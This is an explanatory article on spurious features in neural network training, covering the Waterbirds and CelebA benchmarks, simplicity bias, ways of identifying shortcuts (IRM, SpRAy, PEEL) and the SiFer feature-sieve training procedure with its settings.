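# Suppressing spurious features during training to improve out-of-distribution generalisation

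## What spurious features are and why networks rely on them

A neural network that classifies images learns from labelled examples and can use anything in them that helps predict the label. Some of these cues fail on new data. For example, a scanner may leave a mark on every X-ray it takes, and if the hospital that owns it treats the sickest patients, the mark predicts disease in that hospital's data but not elsewhere. Out-of-distribution generalisation means accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data. One way to improve it is to weaken the unreliable cues during training.

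The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs, pasted each one onto a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (two kinds of forest), and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The bird's shape is a core feature because its relation to the label holds both in training and in use. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but that relation can change or vanish in use. If every future photograph came with the same 95% match, the background would be a good clue, so whether a feature is spurious depends on where the network will be used.

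### Measuring accuracy by group

A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature. The Waterbirds training set has four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two groups, which make up 5% of the data, contain the bias-conflicting examples, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

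Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network weights that minimise the average loss over the training set, (1/n) Σ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label and n the number of images. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for about 1.2% of the terms in the sum. A network can do badly on all of them with only a small increase in its average loss.

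Ordinary accuracy hides the failure for the same reason. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 images with roughly the proportions of Waterbirds:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Waterbird on water | 240 | 228 | 95% |

Average accuracy is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly, 959 in 1,000 or 95.9%. Unbiased accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies, 77.3%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, 40%. A rule that used only the background would still have an average accuracy of 94% here, but its accuracy on both bias-conflicting groups would be zero.

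Real networks show gaps of this size. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM and measured 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Text classifiers show similar gaps. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are correlated with the contradiction label in the training data, and the ERM model scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. More recent ERM baselines are similar. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.3% average and 62.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

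A network can rely on spurious features and still reach perfect training accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ERM on Waterbirds, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but nothing it learned from those 56 carried over to new waterbirds on land. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training image, the small groups lost accuracy first. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%.

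The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so that there are enough rare cases to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the group accuracies by the training proportions when they report an average. Without that weighting, a network that classified 60% of waterbirds on land correctly could not have an average accuracy above 95.6%, even if it made no other mistakes.

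CelebA, the other very common dataset in this literature, contains about 200,000 portraits of celebrities. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and gender is the spurious feature. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the training counts as 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, so about 94% of the blond training images show women. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, put the share above 99%, which does not match these counts. Their figure may come from the fact that blond men make up under 1% of all training images.

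The shortcut in CelebA is also less symmetrical than in Waterbirds. Most women in the data are not blond either, so gender alone would never justify the answer "blond", but the odds of being blond are about fifteen times lower for men than for women. Accuracy suffers on blond men, for whom the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues reached 41.1%, against 94.8% on average. Jo and colleagues report 47.7% for the same measure. The test set has only 180 blond men, so sampling error alone is close to four points either way, and small differences between methods on this group should be treated with caution.

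### Three kinds of shift

The test data can depart from the training data in ways that call for different remedies, and papers do not always keep them apart.

In the mildest case, the groups stay the same and only their proportions change, so that a known correlation weakens or reverses. Suppose the backgrounds in the invented table swapped places, with 700 landbirds on water and 40 on land, and 240 waterbirds on land and 20 on water. The same network, with the same accuracy in each group, would average 68%. Whatever the proportions, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, as long as the images within each group still look as they did.

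Generalising is harder when the test data contains a context that is missing from the training data. *Change is Hard* (2023), which classifies shifts between subpopulations, treats this as a separate type of shift. NICO, a dataset of animals in different surroundings, is an example: each class appears in seven contexts in training, and the test set adds three new ones. Training cannot give more weight to the new contexts, because it has no examples of them. High worst-group accuracy on the old contexts does not guarantee high accuracy on the new ones.

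Sometimes the whole domain changes, as when images come from a different hospital or camera, or are in a different style. Many things then change at once, possibly including how the core feature looks. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, built a small version of this problem from handwritten digits. Their data come from several environments, which are parts of the data within which the relation between spurious feature and label is fixed. The digit's colour relates to the label differently in each environment, and the images in each environment have watermarks along the edge, drawn from a collection specific to that environment. A network that has learned the watermarks can use them to identify an image's environment and interpret the colour accordingly. This helps in every training environment, but not in a new one with unfamiliar watermarks.

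### Simplicity bias

ERM does little to discourage shortcuts, but this does not explain why a network relies on one when the core feature is at least as predictive. The leading explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest demonstration.

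They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. In their linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces. Their main synthetic dataset has 50 coordinates, of which one is linear and 49 are 5-slabs. Each coordinate by itself predicts the label perfectly.

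Shah and colleagues used a randomisation test to find out which coordinates a trained network uses. They replaced the values of the chosen coordinates with values drawn at random from the whole dataset, which looked normal but carried no information about the label, and left the other coordinates unchanged. Then they measured the network's accuracy and AUC again. AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well the network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing when the classes are balanced.

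Randomising the linear coordinate reduced AUC to 0.5, while randomising all 49 complex coordinates left it at 1.0 and barely changed the distribution of the network's raw scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. So did networks trained on a dataset whose simplest coordinate was a 5-slab among 7-slabs, which suggests that the coordinate a network relies on only has to be simpler than the alternatives. When a network with 2,000 hidden units was trained on one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones, randomising the simple coordinate again reduced AUC to 0.5, and randomising all the complex ones left it at 1.0.

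The networks were able to learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex features, with the same number of examples.

The bias can even reduce accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. In another experiment, the linear coordinate was noisy, so a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any single 7-slab coordinate could reach 100%. The networks still used the noisy coordinate and made about 5% errors on the test set. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

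Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved this observation as a theorem for a fairly broad class of data. They assume that the coordinates are independent given the label, that only one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, and that at least one other separates them perfectly with a more complicated boundary. Under these assumptions, a network with one hidden layer converges to a function of only the coordinate that needs a single cut, however many other coordinates are informative.

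The proof builds on an earlier result by Chizat and Bach. In this setting, if training converges, it ends at the network with the largest margin, meaning the largest worst-case score for the right class among networks with weights of a fixed size. For data of this form, that network puts weight only on the linear coordinate.

The theorem requires infinitely many hidden units, starting weights on a scale at which the network learns new features during training, a minimum separation on the linear coordinate and some further technical assumptions. It covers only networks with one hidden layer because nobody has a comparable description of how deeper networks train. Photographs also lack a single clean linear coordinate. Morwani and colleagues still found a weaker form of the same pattern in real image data, including Waterbirds, where the trained networks depended on a low-dimensional projection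 of the input even though the rest of the input held useful information.

Shah and colleagues hypothesise that the spurious features in real data tend to be simple, but their constructed datasets cannot test this. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews work showing that the bias towards simple features also helps networks to generalise in many tasks, so a simple feature may well be the right one to use.

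### When the shortcut wins

Work since 2020 suggests that a network's reliance on a spurious feature depends on both how strongly the feature shows up in the input and how often it agrees with the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the two in a toy model with one core feature of strength c and one spurious feature of strength s that matches the label with probability p. The spurious feature dominates a linear model's behaviour on the bias-conflicting examples when s(2p − 1) exceeds c. At p = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to dominate, while at p = 0.6 it would have to be five times as strong.

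The training algorithm also affects which features a network relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, on images of digits that contain a spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its bias favoured the digit, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because gradient descent's bias then favoured the pixel.

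Marty and colleagues also account for the amount of training data. They treat learning as compression, in which a network behaves as if it minimised L + N·D. Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule the network has learned, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple shortcut has a smaller L but a larger D than the core rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut takes 500 bits to describe and has a D of 0.30, while the core rule takes 2,000 bits and has a D of 0.05. The core rule then has the smaller total once N exceeds 1,500 / 0.25, or 6,000 examples. In their experiments on coloured digits, networks switched between features as this kind of calculation predicts.

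This fits the main result of Shah and colleagues rather well. If both features predict the label perfectly, D is the same for both, so no amount of data will favour the complex one. The noisy-feature experiment fits less well. The compression account predicts that networks will switch to the complex features at some sample size, but they had not switched even with enough data to learn those features in isolation. The switch may require a larger sample.

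### Features a network contains but does not use

Shah and colleagues also built an image version of their test, which later papers usually call CIFAR-MNIST. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. The digit and the object each determine the label perfectly, so which one is spurious depends on which relation someone decides will hold when the model is used. Researchers like the dataset because they can break either relation and observe the effect.

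Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on a dataset that pairs digits with photographs, using only the digits. Randomising the photographs did not change their output. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs contained useful information that the networks were able to learn.

Whether any of that information survives inside the trained network is a separate question, which researchers study with a probe. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a frozen network's internal representation. Tiwari and Shenoy, who proposed the feature sieve to erase simple features at early layers, train a linear probe on one layer's representation to recover a chosen feature, such as whether the image shows a car or a truck, regardless of the digit. The probe's accuracy on test images is the feature's decodability at that layer.

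In an ERM network trained on CIFAR-MNIST, the object could be decoded to some extent from the earlier layers but less well from the later ones, where the digit dominated. The network had computed part of the complex feature and then partly lost it. This loss is not inevitable. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds with a constrained form of gradient descent. Probes recovered the CIFAR object much better from the middle layers of networks trained in later rounds than from the middle layers of those trained in early rounds.

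A feature can be decodable from a network's layers without affecting its output. The randomisation test shows whether a feature changes the output, while a probe shows only whether a simple classifier can read the feature from a given layer. In an ERM network trained on CIFAR-MNIST, for example, the object is partly decodable from the early layers but has no effect on the label the network assigns.

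## Deciding which features to suppress

The training data alone is not enough to identify which features are spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN* and illustrate it with just two features.

Suppose each image has two binary features, A and B, and a binary label. A matches the label in 75% of images and B in 85%. Both match it in 63.75% of images, only A in 11.25%, only B in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. The images come from two environments of equal size, but nobody recorded which environment each image came from.

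Two causal models produce exactly these frequencies. In Model 1, A is the core feature and determines the label with a 25% error rate. The label then influences B, more strongly in one environment than in the other. In Model 2, B is the core feature and determines the label with a 15% error rate, and the label influences A by an amount that varies between environments.

| Agreement with the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both together |
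|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: A (core) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model 1: B (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Model 2: A (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Model 2: B (core) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Without the environment columns, the two models look the same. More data from the same source would only make the estimates of the four frequencies more precise. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any data containing core and spurious features of this kind, another causal model with a different set of core features gives the same distribution.

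*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a short proof of the resulting trade-off. It concerns the images in which A and B point to different labels and the core feature is right. The correct answer for these images is A's under Model 1 and B's under Model 2. A classifier gives each image one answer, so its accuracies on these images under the two models always add up to 100%.

Lin and colleagues turned both models into image datasets of coloured digits. Shape is the core feature in one dataset and colour in the other. The spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images.

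| Test accuracy | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the core feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong, and EIIL uses an ERM model to infer the environments. EIIL assumes that the feature ERM relies on more is the spurious one. ERM relies more on colour in both datasets, so EIIL works when shape is core and fails when colour is core. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does well on both, but it was the only method in the table given environment labels. Any method for suppressing spurious features therefore needs either outside information or an assumption about what such features are like.

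### Group labels

The most direct option is for a person to name the spurious feature and record its value for each image. Some methods need these labels for all the training and validation data, while others need them only for a small balanced subset. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several correction methods on small, heavily biased datasets and consider manual labelling infeasible for larger ones.

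Group labels can also be wrong or ambiguous. One dataset contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a network has to classify as primordial or growing. The valid criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so size is a spurious feature. Size is continuous, and many follicles lie close to the line between small and large. CelebA's attribute labels also contain errors and inconsistencies.

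A more basic limitation is that labels for one feature do nothing about another that nobody has noticed.

### Environments

Many datasets record the hospital, camera or date behind each image. Someone with this information can assume that the core feature's relation to the label is the same in every environment while the spurious feature's relation varies, instead of having to name the spurious feature. This assumption is enough to solve the two-feature example, because only the core feature agrees with the label at the same rate in both environments.

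IRM aims to learn a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. To measure how far a representation falls short of this, Lin and colleagues train an extra classifier on it for each environment. If an extra classifier has a lower loss in its environment than the shared one, the representation contains a feature whose relation to the label varies between environments. Under Model 1, a classifier that uses B should give it more weight in the second environment than in the first, so the extra classifiers do better. If the representation contains only A, the extra classifiers have no advantage. The training loss penalises the sum of these differences in loss.

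If the environments are unknown, ZIN is designed to infer them from auxiliary information, such as the time or place of each observation. It searches for the division of the data that maximises the penalty, while the network is trained to minimise the total loss. The division can depend only on the auxiliary information, so the method still needs information besides images and labels.

The method works only if the spurious feature's relation to the label varies between environments while the core feature's stays the same. If B had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would have looked as stable as A, and the penalty would have missed it. If the core feature's relation to the label also varied, for example because two hospitals used different diagnostic criteria, the method would penalise the core feature. Lin and colleagues cite reports that IRM is less effective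 with large networks, and earlier work attributes much of this to overfitting.

### The assumption that spurious features are simple

Another approach is to assume that the spurious feature is the simple one, which the network learns first. This assumption needs no annotation, and it underlies the feature sieve and methods that infer groups from a model's errors. It fails on the dataset of coloured digits in which colour is the core feature. CelebA may be a milder counterexample. Delzer and Bender regard gender as the most complex spurious feature in their study, because a network has to combine cues such as beards, make-up and chin shape, while they call blond hair, the core feature, relatively simple.

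Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested the assumption on synthetic data in which they could set the complexity of each feature. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. A core function of some positions determines the label exactly, a spurious function uses other positions, and the rest are noise. A parameter λ sets the fraction of examples in which the two functions agree. At λ = 0.5 they are unrelated.

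Qiu and colleagues used two families of functions. A parity function is the product of its positions, so knowing all but one of them gives a network no information about the result. A staircase function is the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term builds on the one before, so a network can learn it step by step. They think staircases are closer to real data, partly because their learning curves look more like those of real datasets.

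They trained a small network on a fresh batch of examples at each step, which ruled out memorisation. With λ = 0.9, a spurious parity of 4 positions and a core parity of 10, the network learned the spurious feature first and the core feature much later, as the assumption predicts. With staircases of 7 and 14 positions, it learned both features at the same time.

This matters for methods that use a network stopped early in training to guess which examples are bias-conflicting. Qiu and colleagues tried two of them, JTT and SPARE. Both identified these examples well on the parity data. On the staircase data, the intersection over union of the guessed and true sets stayed below 0.5, and giving the guessed examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened on images that paired a harder spurious feature with a harder core feature. The usual benchmarks have spurious features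 that are much simpler than the core ones, so success on them is weak evidence that the assumption holds elsewhere.

A spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature, even when the two are nearly equal in complexity. Qiu and colleagues calculate that once part of the network has learned the spurious feature, it already predicts most labels, so the gradient for learning the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size. That is 36% at λ = 0.9 and about 4% at λ = 0.99. Given unlimited fresh data, the network still learned the core function perfectly at λ = 0.99.

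The network still encoded the spurious feature after learning the core one. At high values of λ, the spurious feature's decodability and the weights attached to it stayed high after long training, even with regularisation. They declined only when λ was around 0.6. The likely reason is that the network's confidence in the core feature stays finite, so adding a little of the spurious feature reduces the loss on the majority of examples by more than it increases the loss on the rest. Both features can therefore be decodable at the end of training, so finding a feature with a probe does not show whether it is spurious.

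Qiu and colleagues saw similar learning dynamics on Waterbirds and other image datasets. But their synthetic inputs keep the core and spurious positions completely separate, which may not be true of real images.

### The amount of data

In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, the preferred feature also depends on the amount of data. They estimated L, the length of a rule, by training networks on increasingly large samples and adding up how much worse each one predicted the next examples than the final network did. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

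In the earlier invented example, the core rule (L = 2,000 bits, D = 0.05 extra bits per example) needed more than 6,000 examples to beat the shortcut. There can also be an upper limit on the number of examples for which the core rule wins, if the images contain complicated cues to their environment. Suppose a third rule infers the environment from the background, with L = 10,000 and D = 0.01. It overtakes the core rule at 8,000 / 0.04, or 200,000 examples. The network would use the core feature between 6,000 and 200,000 examples and something less reliable outside that range.

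Marty and colleagues tested both limits on their coloured digits, training networks to classify whether a digit was below 5. In one experiment, colour matched the label in 75% of images and the digit matched it in all of them. Networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when there was more. In the other, they flipped 15% of the labels, so that the digit alone could give at most 85% accuracy, and used 50 watermark patterns per environment. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate sample sizes, then shifted to the watermarks as the sample grew. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

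In the watermark experiment, the spurious cue is more complicated than the digit and the network learns it last, so a method that suppressed the first useful feature would suppress the digit. The evidence comes from fully connected networks with two hidden layers, because estimating L requires training many networks from scratch. It is unclear how well the predictions apply to large pretrained models.

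### Clusters of attribution maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups images by what a trained network used to classify them. It first makes a heatmap for each image, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation. This procedure passes the network's output score back through the layers, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until the whole score has been divided among the pixels.

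SpRAy then connects each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The strength of a connection can be exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two heatmaps and σ controls how fast the strength falls with distance. The leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from these connections give each image a few coordinates that place it close to images with similar heatmaps. A person or a clustering algorithm divides the images into clusters, and a person decides whether each cluster reflects a valid way of classifying. Labelling a whole cluster with one decision takes far less work than labelling images one at a time.

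Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, and each minority group had only 8 training images and 2 validation images. SpRAy worked well on synthetic images of a red square, where the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. It did much worse on portraits in which the opacity of a watermark was correlated with smiling. They got usable labels for only one of the two versions of that dataset, and the two groups that SpRAy identified as minorities in that version contained 13 of the 20 true minority images and 29 others. They got no usable labels for hair colour and gender.

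They suspect that groups this small contain too few similar heatmaps to form a cluster. The watermark was also a harder test than the one in Lapuschkin and colleagues' original demonstration, because it appeared in every image and only its opacity varied.

SpRAy sometimes found a different feature from the one it was being used to find. It grouped tissue images by whether a black bar covered part of them, and portraits by background colour. Both features may have been spurious, but there were no labels to check this against.

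The method also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and network layers, then drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same clusters.

### Edits of a suspected feature

Alavi's PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn) procedure works on the same principle as the randomisation test of Shah and colleagues, but it edits the suspected feature in ways that should not change the correct label, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.

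The procedure starts from an ERM model and a list of candidate edits. It applies each edit to held-out images, and an automatic validator rejects results in which the object itself seems to have changed. PEEL then measures the average absolute change in the model's logit margin (its raw score for one class relative to the other), both for each candidate and for "null" edits that should be irrelevant, such as mirroring or slightly cropping the image. A candidate passes only if it moves the margin significantly more than the strongest null edit does, after correction for the number of tests.

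PEEL then audits a random sample of the accepted edits. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the share that changed the object and drops the edit if the bound is too high. It retrains the model on images with the remaining edits and repeats the process until no candidate beats the null edits.

The audit is essential because editing the core feature also changes the model's output. Alavi showed this on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, where one candidate edit replaced the bird with a bird of the other class but kept the old label. The first round flagged the background, the watermark and the bird. All 50 bird edits in the audit sample were bad, so PEEL dropped that edit and kept the other two. The test against null edits shows which features the model uses, but deciding which of them are spurious requires a judgement about what the label means.

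Measuring the margin also works better than counting changed predictions. Suppose the core feature contributes 1 to the score and two spurious features contribute 0.8 each. Reversing one spurious feature lowers the score from 2.6 to 1, so the prediction stays the same. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which makes the prediction wrong. In an experiment with eight spurious features, a test based on changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, while the margin test found all eight.

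PEEL can also propose its own edits. It compares images that the model gets wrong, or is unsure about, with images that it classifies correctly and confidently. A vision-language model captions both sets, and a language model turns the significant differences into hypotheses about the context, such as "forest background". The choice of null edit matters much more here, because the model's scores on these images are already extreme and almost any large edit moves them. With ordinary null edits, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits. It confirmed none when Alavi used a null edit of the same kind as the candidate, such as swapping one forest for another, but he made that change only after seeing the problem.

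Poor edits also cause errors. When an image generator made the edits, only 14–43% of the accepted background edits changed the background from one type to the other. On CelebA, the procedure correctly flagged gender as a possible spurious feature but could not produce a usable edit for it. In one run, the audit rejected the direct gender edit, leaving only an edit of beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs, no edits remained.

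## Training with a feature sieve

Unlike an edit, the feature sieve doesn't require someone to propose a feature first. It treats a feature as suspect if an extra network, attached partway up the main one, can use it to predict the label. Tiwari and Shenoy call their version SiFer, for "sieving features for robust learning". SiFer trains the extra network to find such features, changes the early layers of the main network so that the extra network can no longer use them, and repeats the cycle throughout training.

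The method addresses networks' tendency to rely on simple features and neglect complex ones. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-MNIST, networks ignored the photograph, and Yunis recounts that larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this. Tiwari and Shenoy assume that networks learn simple features quickly, compute them in the early layers and pass them on to the later ones, which then fail to learn anything more complex. If so, removing a simple feature from the early layers should allow the later layers to learn a complex one.

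### The training loop

SiFer splits the main network at a chosen layer. The lower part, M, turns an image x into a representation h = M(x), and the upper part turns h into a prediction. The auxiliary network, A, also takes h as input and makes a prediction, A(h). Both predictions are probabilities for the same n classes.

There are three losses, all cross-entropies:

- The main loss, L₁, compares the main network's prediction with the true label.
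- The auxiliary loss, L₂, compares the auxiliary network's prediction with the true label.
- The forgetting loss, L_f, compares the auxiliary network's prediction with a uniform target, which gives every class probability 1/n.

An ordinary iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a mini-batch and compute h and both predictions.
2. Update the whole main network with α₁L₁, where α₁ is a fixed weight.
3. Update the auxiliary network with α₂L₂. Block the gradient at h, so that this loss does not change the main network.

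Once every F iterations, there is also a forgetting step:

1. Freeze the auxiliary network and the upper part of the main network.
2. Compute α₃L_f and pass its gradient back through the frozen auxiliary network into the lower part.
3. Update the lower part only, then unfreeze the rest and continue.

The auxiliary network therefore detects features in ordinary iterations and is held fixed in forgetting steps, where it is used for measurement. Blocking the gradient in ordinary iterations matters because the auxiliary loss would otherwise train the lower layers to make the label easy to predict from h, which would create or strengthen the features that SiFer is meant to remove. An early version of the paper, from February 2023, describes both networks as trained by ordinary back-propagation and does not mention the block, so anyone implementing the method from that version would need to add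 it. *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2024) describes the block explicitly.

The pseudo-code in the original paper is also less precise than the prose. On every F-th iteration, it adds α₃L_f to the other two losses and makes a single update to all the weights. If this were implemented literally, the auxiliary network could reduce the forgetting loss by shrinking its own output weights to zero and predicting equal probabilities for every image, while the feature stayed in the lower layers. Freezing the auxiliary network prevents this, because the loss can then be reduced only by changing h. The 2024 article describes training and forgetting as separate iterations, which is the safer design to copy.

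Batch normalisation and the optimiser can both change parts of the model that are meant to be frozen. Batch normalisation layers, which standard ResNet blocks contain, update their running averages on every forward pass in training mode, even if their weights are fixed. Putting the frozen parts in evaluation mode stops these updates. An optimiser with momentum or weight decay can also keep moving weights whose current gradient is zero. Giving each part of the model its own optimiser prevents this.

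The forgetting loss uses neither the true label nor any information about which feature is spurious. The forgetting step therefore removes whatever feature the auxiliary network uses to predict the label, even if it is the core feature.

### One forgetting step in numbers

Take a task with two classes, and suppose the auxiliary network gives an image the raw scores, or logits, (2, 0). The softmax function turns these into probabilities of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 1/(e² + 1) = 0.12. The forgetting loss is

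L_f = −½(ln 0.88 + ln 0.12) = 1.13.

With two classes, the minimum of the forgetting loss is ln 2 = 0.69, reached when both probabilities are 0.5. With n classes the minimum is ln n, which is 1.79 for six classes and 2.30 for ten. The loss therefore stays above zero even when training is working correctly.

The gradient with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus 1/n, which here gives (0.38, −0.38). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first score and raises the second. If the first class is the right answer, the auxiliary network's ordinary loss has a gradient of only (−0.12, 0.12). A confident, correct prediction therefore produces a larger gradient from the forgetting loss than from the ordinary loss.

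The auxiliary network is frozen, so the gradient updates only the layers below it. For example, suppose those layers have a single weight, w, and compute h = w·x, where x is +1 for an image with a zero and −1 for an image with a one. The auxiliary network then computes the logits (2h, 0). With w = 1, an image with a zero gives the logits (2, 0), as above.

The gradient with respect to h is 2 × 0.38 = 0.76, and since x = 1, the gradient with respect to w is also 0.76. For an image with a one, h is −1 and the gradient with respect to h is −0.76. Multiplying by x = −1 again gives a gradient of 0.76 with respect to w, so images from both classes move w towards zero. A step of size 0.5 reduces w from 1 to 0.62 and the forgetting loss from 1.13 to 0.87. At w = 0, the representation contains no information about the digit and the loss is at its minimum.

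The uniform target is also why the process stops when w reaches zero. A loss that rewarded the auxiliary network for wrong answers would keep pushing w below zero. The digit would then still be present with its sign reversed, and the auxiliary network could soon learn to use it again.

Real representations have many units, so the lower layers can also reduce the forgetting loss by moving the digit to units that this particular auxiliary network doesn't use. The forgetting loss would then be low although the upper part of the main network could still use the digit. With further training, the auxiliary network can learn to read the digit from its new units, and the next forgetting step can act on it there. Meanwhile, training on the main loss also updates the lower layers, and it will restore the digit for as long as the digit helps to predict the label. How much of the digit remains in the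 final network depends on the balance between the two losses. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that finding and erasing features can interfere with each other, which is why they separate forgetting steps by a tunable interval.

### The settings

Tiwari and Shenoy used a ResNet-18, which has four stages of two blocks each. They attached the auxiliary network, a stack of blocks of the same type, after the first, second or third stage. They trained the model with stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. For the real-image datasets, they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the lower layers already held many general features before SiFer removed anything.

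| Setting | What it controls | Values searched |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The stage after which the auxiliary network is attached | 1 to 3 |
| Depth | The size of the auxiliary network | 1 to 9 |
| α₁ | The weight of the main loss | Fixed at 10 |
| α₂ | The weight of the auxiliary loss | 0.1 to 100 |
| α₃ | The weight of the forgetting loss | 0.1 to 100 |
| F | The number of iterations between forgetting steps | 10 to 90, in tens |

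The search draws α₂ and α₃ from log-uniform distributions, so a value between 0.1 and 1 is as likely as one between 10 and 100.

The auxiliary network's position and depth determine which features SiFer can find. An auxiliary network attached after the first stage receives features computed by only two blocks, while one attached after the third stage receives features computed by six. A deeper auxiliary network can combine the features it receives into more complex ones. Position also determines where features are erased, because a forgetting step changes all the layers below the auxiliary network and no others.

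The weight α₂ affects how quickly the auxiliary network adapts when the representation changes. It doesn't directly affect the main network because of the blocked gradient. The weight α₃ sets the size of each forgetting step. A longer interval F gives the auxiliary network more time to find features, but it also gives the main network more time to rebuild what the last forgetting step removed.

Position, depth and interval allow 243 combinations, not counting the two loss weights. Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings by validation accuracy (unbiased accuracy for CelebA), so the result depends on which images are in the validation set. The next table gives their chosen values. BAR (Biased Activity Recognition) contains photographs of six human activities whose usual backgrounds change in the test set. Tiwari and Shenoy tuned the settings for BAR twice, once on held-out training images and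 once on images from the test set. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

| Dataset | Position | Depth | α₂ | α₃ | F | α₃ / (α₁F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, validated on training images | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 70 | 0.6% |
| BAR, validated on test images | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 1.0% |
| CelebA | 2 | 2 | 25 | 15 | 50 | 3.0% |
| NICO | 1 | 2 | 1 | 75 | 70 | 10.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 70 | 0.6% |

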